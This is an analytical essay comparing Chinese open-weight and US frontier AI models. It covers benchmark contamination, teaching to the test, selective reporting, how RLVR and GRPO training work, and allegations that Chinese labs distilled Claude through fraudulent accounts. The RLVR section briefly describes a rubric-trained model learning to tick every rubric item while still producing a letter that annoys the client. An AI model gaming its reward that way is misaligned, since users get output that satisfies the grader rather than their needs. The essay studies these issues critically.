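When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, it was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, where it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It was about eight months behind in an evaluation by CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests in advance and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.

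DeepSeek doesn't seem to have misreported its scores, since CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced the developer's result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also gives a short lag, 2.2 months, by matching DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their Intelligence Index scores. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, runs the index's tests itself, but public tests still made up about 80% of the index's weight in mid-2026. So the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month one probably depends more on which tests people used than on who ran them.

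Test results can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions in training, if its developer trained it for that kind of test, or if the developer left out tests the model did badly on.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, because developers train on text from much of the public web, and people copy benchmark questions into papers, forums and code repositories. Outsiders can rarely search the training data to check for it directly. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla counted in a September 2026 report came with the full data recipe that the official definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

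Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. The AIME, an American maths exam, is useful for this because its organisers write new problems every year. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 exam with the 2025 one in its index, and many models from that period have scores on both. The table shows six models that scored between 80% and 91% on the older exam.

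| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 89.3% | 76.0% | −13.3 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 84.7% | 61.0% | −23.7 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 84.0% | 82.0% | −2.0 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 90.3% | 88.3% | −2.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 87.7% | −1.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 73.3% | −9.0 |

In a wider comparison of such scores, seven Chinese models did an average of 13.7 points worse on the 2025 exam, and 11 American models did an average of 4.1 points worse. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so the newer exam wasn't harder for people.

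This is weak evidence of contamination in Chinese models. When the falls are measured as a share of each model's score, the difference between Chinese and Western models has a p-value of 0.09. Scores from two other testers showed smaller differences, with falls of 19% and 16% in one case and 11.2% and 10.8% in the other. The falls also varied more among Chinese developers than between the two groups, since Qwen3 lost two points and MiniMax-M1 lost almost 24.

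We also can't determine the cause of a fall from the scores alone, because a model trained heavily on the style of earlier exams could lose points on a new one without having seen the old questions. All these models are more than a year old, so we can infer little from the comparison about Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

### Training for a familiar kind of test

A developer can raise a model's score on a test without having the test questions. Anyone can look up what a Terminal-Bench task involves, write thousands of similar tasks and train a model on them. The model does get better at that kind of task, so the score is misleading only when people treat it as a measure of other abilities. This kind of training is especially easy for tests whose answers a program can check.

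Private tests offer only partial protection against developers training for them. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks of AA-Briefcase private but publishes a sample and a detailed description of the format and grading. Any leak is also more likely to help American developers, because testers have to send their questions to closed models but can run open-weight ones themselves.

To detect this kind of training, a tester can test the same skill in a different form, or use a benchmark that developers have had no reason to prepare for. CAISI's results hint at what such tests would show. DeepSeek V4 Pro's three widest gaps to GPT-5.5 were on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the public hacking challenges, none of which appears in DeepSeek's technical report. We'd expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained mainly for the tests it planned to report, but also if it had left out its bad results.

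### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can give the wrong overall impression by publishing only some of its model's scores, even if they are all accurate. Across all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an average of five percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6, but on the five maths and science benchmarks it scored two points above. A developer that published only those five scores would show its model slightly ahead.

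The remedy is to choose the tests before seeing the results, as CAISI did, or to run the tests that the developer left out. Comparing what different developers choose to publish can also help. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 developers, including China's Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai, highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Across 139 releases, the developers highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release.

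The two countries' developers also favoured different tests. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, ranked first among Chinese developers and sixth among Western ones. MMMU, which includes images, ranked second in the West and 30th in China. Chinese and American announcements often have few tests in common.

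Baack and colleagues' figures don't suggest that Chinese developers are more selective than Western ones. Of the benchmarks used by the four Chinese developers, 64.7% were used by only one of them, compared with 70.3% for the seven Western developers, even though overlap is less likely in a smaller group. Developers reported their models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. However, the study covers announcements and blog posts but not technical reports, which often have longer tables. Developers can also have honest reasons for choosing different tests, since a company whose model can't read images has no reason to report MMMU.

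Developers also decide which score to publish for a rival. In Moonshot's October table, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 21.5 points on HLE-Diamond. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured a gap of 31 points, with Kimi at 37% and Opus at 68%. Most of the discrepancy comes from the Opus score, which Moonshot gave as 60.9%. Different settings could explain this, and Moonshot did at least publish a test on which its own model was far behind.

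### Seventeen benchmarks compared

In May 2026 Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the private benchmark WeirdML, compared how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on public and private tests. The analysis covers nine public and eight private benchmarks, with most of the scores taken from Epoch AI's collection. Restricting the open-weight group to Chinese models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onwards.

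Ihle set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, so the lag at each of them is 4.3 months. When the same two models defined the lag at several thresholds of one benchmark, Ihle counted the pair once. This produced about 110 lags, and Ihle dated each to the open model's release and drew smoothed trends through them.

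By May 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the similar pattern suggests that the growth is real.

The private figure differs from the usual backward-looking lag, though, because its average includes gaps longer than the new model's own distance behind the frontier. A strong open model can pass several thresholds at once, including easy ones that closed models passed long before. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an official score of 40% on ARC-AGI-2, for example, the gap would be about five months for thresholds that closed models first passed in November 2025, and eight or nine months for lower ones.

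This matters more for private tests, because fewer people can run them. As of May, the newest Chinese model that METR had tested was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025, and a model can't be recorded as reaching a threshold until someone tests it. Ihle rejected thresholds at which a missing model would probably have changed the result. But Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements, and Ihle changed its decisions only to include more data.

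The quality of the scores differs between the groups too. A single organisation ran each of the eight private benchmarks. Only three of the nine public ones have scores that all come from one independent tester, and several of the others rely on developers' own figures. Ihle lists other possible biases:

- Outside hosts may have run the open models badly, which would lengthen the lag, especially on private tests.
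- OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them in. Either would make the private lag too long.
- The first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky, which favours whichever group had more models tested, usually the closed one.

Most of these biases lengthen the private lag. But Ihle suspects that the lag on real work is longer than on any benchmark, because closed developers have more paying business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. Ihle calls this speculation, and it can't be tested with the data.

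According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla later fitted trends to METR's results, which are among Ihle's eight private benchmarks, and found a much shorter lag of about 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its method and date differ from Ihle's. Still, private tests evidently don't always show a lag of eight months or more.

### The Intelligence Index before and after version 5

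Artificial Analysis has been giving private tests more weight in its index to stop developers from gaming it. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the weight in June 2026. Two updates in September raised their share to 40% and then 45%, and version 5 raised it to 60% in late October.

The table shows the two revisions in 2026 that changed the gap most. In each row, the Chinese models stayed the same and only the tests changed.

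| Revision | Private share afterwards | Leading closed model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June) | 20% | GPT-5.5: 60 to 55 | Kimi K2.6: 54 to 43 | 6 to 12 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 (October) | 60% | Top score: 58 to 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 to 46 | 3 to 12 |

(Kimi K3.1 Pro's later score of 47 probably reflects a regrading of one physics test in November.)

IT之家 concluded that version 5 had removed points that models had gained by optimising for public questions. The individual tests don't fit that explanation well. Version 5 took 40% of the index's weight away from existing public tests, but 25% went to two new public tests and only 15% to a new private one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's most noticeable deficits were on the two new public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels neither as private.

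HLE-Diamond is a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Kimi scored 31 points lower than Opus 5.5 on it, which at a weight of 10% accounts for 3.1 of the 12 index points between them. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research. Kimi scored 34% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. Opus 5.5 was 4.8 points behind Astra on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. If the margin was similar in Artificial Analysis' runs, Opus led Kimi by about 24 points, which at a weight of 15% would account for another 3.6 index points.

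These two public tests, with a quarter of the weight, therefore account for nearly seven of the 12 points. The remaining three-quarters of the weight, most of it on private tests, accounts for about five. This breakdown covers the gap after the revision but doesn't fully explain the change, which also depends on how much the old tests contributed to the old gap. Kimi was almost level with Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, by Moonshot's figures, so removing that test would have widened the gap whatever replaced it.

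Chinese models also did well on several private tests. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes. Opus 5.5 led, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, compared with 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, according to Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 came third on AutomationBench-AA with 62.2%, behind GPT-6 Astra with 68.5% and xAI's Grok 4.6 with 66.7%. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase with a rating of 1,543, close behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574.

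Kimi K3.1 Pro leads one of the public tests in version 5. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives it 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The test has 66 tasks with three attempts at each, so Kimi's lead over Gemini is four attempts out of 198, which is best treated as a tie.

In both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent works on public tasks through a command line and a program checks the results. Kimi ties for the lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Differences in secrecy or checkability can't explain this gap. Kimi may have less scientific knowledge, which would fit its low score on HLE-Diamond, or Moonshot may have trained it more for the older and better-known Terminal-Bench tasks.

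The 29-point gap also doesn't imply a long lag. Claude Fable 5.1, which led the Intelligence Index in early September, solved only 40% of the tasks on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Kimi's 34% comes from a different setup, but it's not far below what one of the best American models scored about two months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic made a sudden jump with GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

### Harder, newer or secret?

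Private tests tend to differ from public ones in more than secrecy, and any of these differences could widen the gap. One is difficulty, for which the best evidence is the June revision of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three public tests with harder versions that include more agentic tasks, dropped another test and changed the weights. It added no private tests, but GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 was double what Artificial Analysis had measured only weeks earlier. Harder tests can evidently widen the gap without being private, although the new versions may also have removed some of the advantage that models gained from training for the old ones.

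A new public test works much like a private one for a while, because nobody has had time to train on it. That may be why Terminal-Bench-Science, though public, produces the kind of results some people expect from a private test. If so, Chinese scores on it should rise faster than American scores over the next few releases, without a similar rise on private science tests.

The tests' Western origin is a weaker explanation for the wider gap on private tests. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, and American models grade parts of it, which could lower Chinese models' scores in general. But the best-known public tests, such as AIME and GPQA, are also American, so Western origin alone wouldn't make the gap wider on private ones. Kimi K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, which is in English and was judged by American models, and that is evidence against a strong effect.

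Bad hosting may explain part of Ihle's private figure, but it probably doesn't explain the version 5 results. When Artificial Analysis published those results, Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the scores almost certainly came from Moonshot's own service. CAISI hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on cloud-based chips, and still found a lag of eight months.

An experiment could separate these explanations. One team would write a large pool of tasks at the same time and split it at random into two halves, so that the halves matched in difficulty, age, language and subject. The team would publish one half and keep the other secret, wait until developers in both countries had released new models, and then run those models on both halves with the same settings. If Chinese models scored higher on the published half than on the secret half, and by a wider margin than American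 models did, exposure to the questions would be the likely reason.

The test would have to be large. If each model solves about half the tasks and the errors are independent, the standard error of the comparison is about

1 / √n

where n is the number of tasks in each half. With 400 tasks in each half, that's five percentage points, so the experiment could detect an advantage of ten points but probably not one of five. Fewer tasks would do if the models tended to fail on the same ones. The split in FrontierMath Tier 4, between problems that OpenAI had and problems held back from it, was far too small for this.

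Such an experiment would not detect training for a familiar kind of test, because that training would raise scores on both halves equally. To detect it, the experiment would need a third set that requires the same skills in an unfamiliar form, such as the same software faults presented as a written report instead of a coding task. A matching pool written in Chinese by Chinese authors would also show how much the tests' origin matters.

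## Why training on checkable answers lifts maths and coding scores

Tests that a program can mark are also easy to train for, because a program can mark practice answers by the million. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a problem, a program checks the answer, and the developer adjusts the model to make right answers more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes RLVR as the dominant part of recent training for both open and closed models. (Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects.)

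### How the training works

DeepSeek published a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, DeepSeek later used it for its V3 and R1 models. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A marker scores each answer. In RLVR the marker is a program that gives 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out.
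3. The developer's software compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the score of answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

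When answers are marked right or wrong, the training weights for right and wrong answers to a question depend only on the share the model gets right. If that share is q, it follows from the definitions in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) that a right answer has weight √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one has weight −√(q/(1 − q)). A right answer therefore counts for more on a question the model usually fails than on one it usually gets right.

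If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The standard deviation is also zero, so developers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

The problems therefore have to suit the model's level. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, it will get at least one right about 47% of the time. A model that solves the problem half the time will almost always produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, even in eight attempts.

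Two safeguards keep step 4 from changing the model too much. A cap limits how far one update can shift the probability of each token, and a penalty discourages large departures from an earlier version of the model. In the simplest form of the method, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess as much as it reinforces a sound solution.

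DeepSeek used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 school and contest maths questions. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of contest problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that DeepSeek had left out of this stage of training.

### Why maths and code suit it

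In that DeepSeek experiment, a second model scored the answers instead of a program, so it was not quite RLVR. GRPO works with any source of scores, so in principle a developer can use it to train a model to write letters or give advice. Maths and code are special because marking takes little effort and it is hard for a wrong answer to score well.

Training requires marking a very large number of answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly small experiment of 200 steps, each with 512 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 1.6 million answers in total. At five minutes per answer, a person would need about 70 working years to mark them. The experiment used a program to compare each final maths answer with the correct one. In a variant with coding problems, the program also ran each piece of code against ten tests.

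A letter to an angry client can't be checked against a correct answer. The developer can pay people to rate letters, train a model to predict their ratings, or write a rubric, which is a list of what a good letter should contain, and have a model judge apply it. All of these cost more or can go wrong more easily. If the rubric gives marks for apologising, explaining the fault and offering a refund, the model may learn to do all three in a letter that still annoys the client. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that as the trained model improves, an old scoring model may no longer be good enough to guide it. DeepSeek experimented with retraining the scoring model during training. A program that compares numbers doesn't need retraining, though it can miss bad reasoning.

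Chinese developers have got round this in at least front-end design, where their models have led a ranking based on users' votes. They must have found a way to train for taste, or their models must have acquired it from other training.

### Do the gains carry over?

RLVR can produce an uneven profile only if training a model on maths improves some skills more than others. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two small models on 48,000 maths problems. One was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been through only the first stage of training, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which already worked as an assistant. They then ran both on 18 benchmarks. The table shows seven of these, with all figures in percentages.

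| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | Contest maths | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
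| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Outside maths, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on four. On science, planning and tool use, the same training raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. Some score changes may have little to do with ability. For example, Qwen's CoQA score probably started so low because a model without assistant training often doesn't answer in the expected format.

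Other experiments have found more transfer, mostly between kinds of reasoning problem:

- *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained separate models on one category of puzzle each and tested them on categories they hadn't seen. Training on algorithmic tasks raised scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra by 21.8%, even though the model did poorly on the games themselves.
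- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Their GSM8K score rose from 83% to 88%, though the training included no GSM8K questions. Imitating worked examples without the reinforcement stage left the score at 82%.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07% to as much as 24.08%, but tended to make models worse at coding. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training models on easy maths problems, at levels 1 and 2 of its difficulty scale, led to consistent gains at level 3. But training did not reliably give models the skills for harder problems, even when it covered levels 1 to 4.

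Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR helps on some tasks and hurts on others because it mostly changes which approach a model picks. They took 240 questions, collected 16 answers to each from Qwen before training and 16 after, and had another language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the untrained model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list) all 16 times. Favouring one method helps if it suits the next task and hurts otherwise. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question.

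On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, maths training raised Qwen's score on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 27 problems at least once and the trained model solved only 25. Much of the training's effect on this test was therefore to make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. RLVR can also extend what a model can do. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved on a single attempt, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

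*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing an approach from carrying it out. Its models were trained on artificial puzzles and tested on maths. A model trained on a mixture of puzzles did better on five harder benchmarks, where choosing the right approach mattered more, while a model with narrower training was better at long mechanical calculation. A general habit of looking for structure carried over to maths, but skill at execution still needed practice in the subject.

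These results fit a modest version of the hypothesis, in which RLVR raises scores most reliably in the subject it trains and its effects elsewhere depend on the model and the task. They provide much less evidence about judgement. None of Cheng and colleagues' 18 benchmarks uses human comparisons of essays or advice, and the closest one, IFEval, uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. The models are also very small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B. Leading developers train on many subjects at once, partly to prevent the losses in the table.

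### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs or gradings of a stronger one, the teacher. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

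Cheng and colleagues' experiment also suggests that distillation can teach a model a lot at little cost. They trained fresh copies of the same two models on 40,000 worked maths solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RLVR. The distilled Qwen also beat the RLVR-trained version in science, scoring 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

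The losses were large too. Qwen fell from 29.4% to 18.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 66.2% to 22.0% on IFEval. Gemma gained less in maths and fell further in coding, from 30.5% to 8.9%, perhaps because a Qwen teacher suits a Qwen student better. Some of these losses are probably due to unfinished answers. Both students scored zero on a science test that allowed only 4,096 tokens, a limit that a model trained to reason at length could reach before answering.

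In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RLVR rewards any method that works, whereas imitation reinforces only the methods the teacher happened to show. If so, a student may miss whatever its developer didn't ask the teacher about, as well as reasoning that the teacher's owner hides from customers. The blogger thezvi argues that distilled models generalise poorly and do best on common tasks and benchmark-like ones, but gives no measurements that separate distillation from other causes. The losses in Cheng and colleagues' work are consistent with that argument, though a company would mix in other kinds of training to avoid them.

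Distillation doesn't obviously favour checkable tasks, however. A developer can use a program to discard a teacher model's faulty code but not its bad advice, though a good teacher's advice is still worth imitating. For a company that lacks the money or staff to judge open-ended answers, a stronger model's answers may be the cheapest substitute. Heavy distillation could therefore narrow the gap in judgement.

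### The allegations and the replies

American companies accuse several Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission on a huge scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Moonshot sought material on agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

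The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic made broader accusations in September, against seven Chinese labs, and attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Anthropic also said that over ten days Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. If Moonshot trained on those answers, as Anthropic believes, it was collecting examples of whatever its customers wanted, including open-ended work. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

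On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, The Information cited unnamed people who said that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

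The Chinese government has replied more fully than the companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The claim about American companies is partly true. Anthropic says it has improved models by distilling its own, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers build products on Chinese open models. The American companies object to the secrecy and the lack of permission.

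The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle whether one model was distilled from another. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that China's embassy called the allegation "entirely unfounded". Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which left only 15 days to train a new model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who pointed to the lack of published evidence.

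Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 was available until Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and a developer can add distilled answers late in training. Cheng and colleagues' whole distillation run took 117 steps. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which would support Kratsios if the company responsible was Moonshot. None of this shows how much Fable contributed to K3.

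Outsiders can examine the models, but this gives only indirect evidence. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported in July that Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research had found K3 calling itself Claude in a significant share of answers. thezvi noticed GLM-5.2 doing the same. These answers suggest that the training data included Claude's writing, though some of it could have come from the public web, and they don't show how much ability the models gained from it.

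The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation also explains why K3 is weak at hacking. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little for K3 to learn from. This is The Decoder's inference, not a finding by the two government institutes that ran the tests. It may be right about hacking, but filters wouldn't explain why GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points at translating software between programming languages, because they don't block those requests.

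The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said in October it had cut the data taken from Claude by about 90% to 99%. This may allow a better test of whether distillation from Claude was the main reason Chinese models kept up. If it was, the next ones should fall further behind, unless their developers can get similar data from other American models.

### What differs between Chinese and American developers

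American companies also train with RLVR, so RLVR alone can't explain why Chinese models would be more uneven. The two groups would also have to differ in how much RLVR they do, which tasks they choose or what kind of model they start from.

Computing power is the best-documented difference. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes Chinese developers as short of it and presents this as part of distillation's appeal. But a shortage would more naturally make a model worse at everything than make it good at maths and bad at judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' fits, ten times as much computing power for maths training raised scores by about 13 points on AIME 2024 and three on LiveCodeBench. On those numbers, a developer short of computing power for RLVR would lose most in the subject it was training. The fits describe one small model, and the returns must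 shrink as scores approach 100%. A shortage could still produce an uneven profile indirectly, by making a company concentrate on a few valuable subjects.

Identical maths training moved Qwen and Gemma in different directions, which is experimental evidence that the starting model matters. It is less clear whether Chinese companies start from worse models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the whole improvement to further training. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the new model beat the much larger Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, so a very large model isn't necessary for high scores on coding agents' tasks. Size doesn't guarantee wide knowledge either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond. Kimi's pretraining data might explain that gap, but neither model's developer publishes enough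 detail to check.

Lambert puts more weight on training environments, the tasks and marking software that RLVR needs. Lambert says leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers, often Chinese, buy the same kind of material later at a steep discount. American companies are now expanding from code into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where useful public data is harder to find. This would explain why Chinese models match American ones on established tasks but trail on newer ones. It fits Kimi K3.1 Pro's much weaker result on the new scientific version of Terminal-Bench than on the established one, but it fits less well with the win by Tencent's Hy4 in the finance professionals' blind test. Lambert gives no spending figures, so the explanation is an informed opinion for now. Interconnects adds that American data companies have begun selling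 to Chinese developers, which could shorten the delay.

Chinese companies may also gain more from good benchmark scores at release. Interconnects argues that results on the Intelligence Index directly affect Z.ai's share price and help it raise money, so Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do. But it also describes quiet tuning towards benchmarks as standard across the industry, and reports that many companies look for the benchmarks on which they are behind and buy data for them. Lambert considers the leading Chinese models genuinely strong and calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting.

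The studies of published scores by SPAR and by Baack and colleagues fit the view that this is an industry norm, because neither found clear signs that Chinese developers select or overstate results more than their Western rivals. But neither study looked at what the companies trained on, so Chinese developers could still tune more heavily while reporting their scores just as fairly.

Interconnects offers two further explanations. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so Z.ai can use that time to raise its scores. That would shorten the lag between publicly released models on whatever Z.ai trains for. GLM-5.3 is also likely to be narrower than Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol, because Z.ai can pick the most valuable uses while the American companies serve customers with many different needs. How narrow a model is depends more on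 the company's business than on its country, and Interconnects notes that GPT-5.2 also got mixed reviews outside coding at release.

There is direct evidence that RLVR improves the subject it trains more than others, and that distillation can do the same. The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes mostly from the American companies themselves. The claims that computing power, pretraining, data budgets or share prices make Chinese models more uneven than American ones are informed guesses.

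Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 would be a good way to test how training affects different skills. The two share a pretrained model, and Z.ai released the weights of both, so an outside tester could run them under the same conditions on new maths problems, new coding tasks and requests for advice, with experts judging the advice blind. If the extra training had raised the maths and coding scores but the experts had no preference between the two models' advice, that would be direct evidence that one Chinese company's training improves some skills more than others. The same comparison on two American models with a shared base would show whether the effect also occurs there.

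## How to grade work that has no single right answer

No program can mark a piece of advice, so comparing the advice of two models requires people, or other models, to judge it. It also requires a clearer idea of what they are judging. Open-ended judgement means making good decisions on tasks that have many acceptable answers, and a tester can examine at least four parts of it separately:

- Choosing what matters in an unclear task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark AA-AnalystAgent. The model has to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport, which means picking the right figures out of its expenditure reports.
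- Weighing conflicting evidence. A tester can supply two sales reports that disagree, one of them out of date, and see which one the model relies on and whether it mentions the conflict.
- Knowing when to stop or ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps itself and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. To test this, half the tasks could lack a fact that matters and the other half a fact that doesn't. A model that always asks would do badly on the second half, and one that never asks would do badly on the first.
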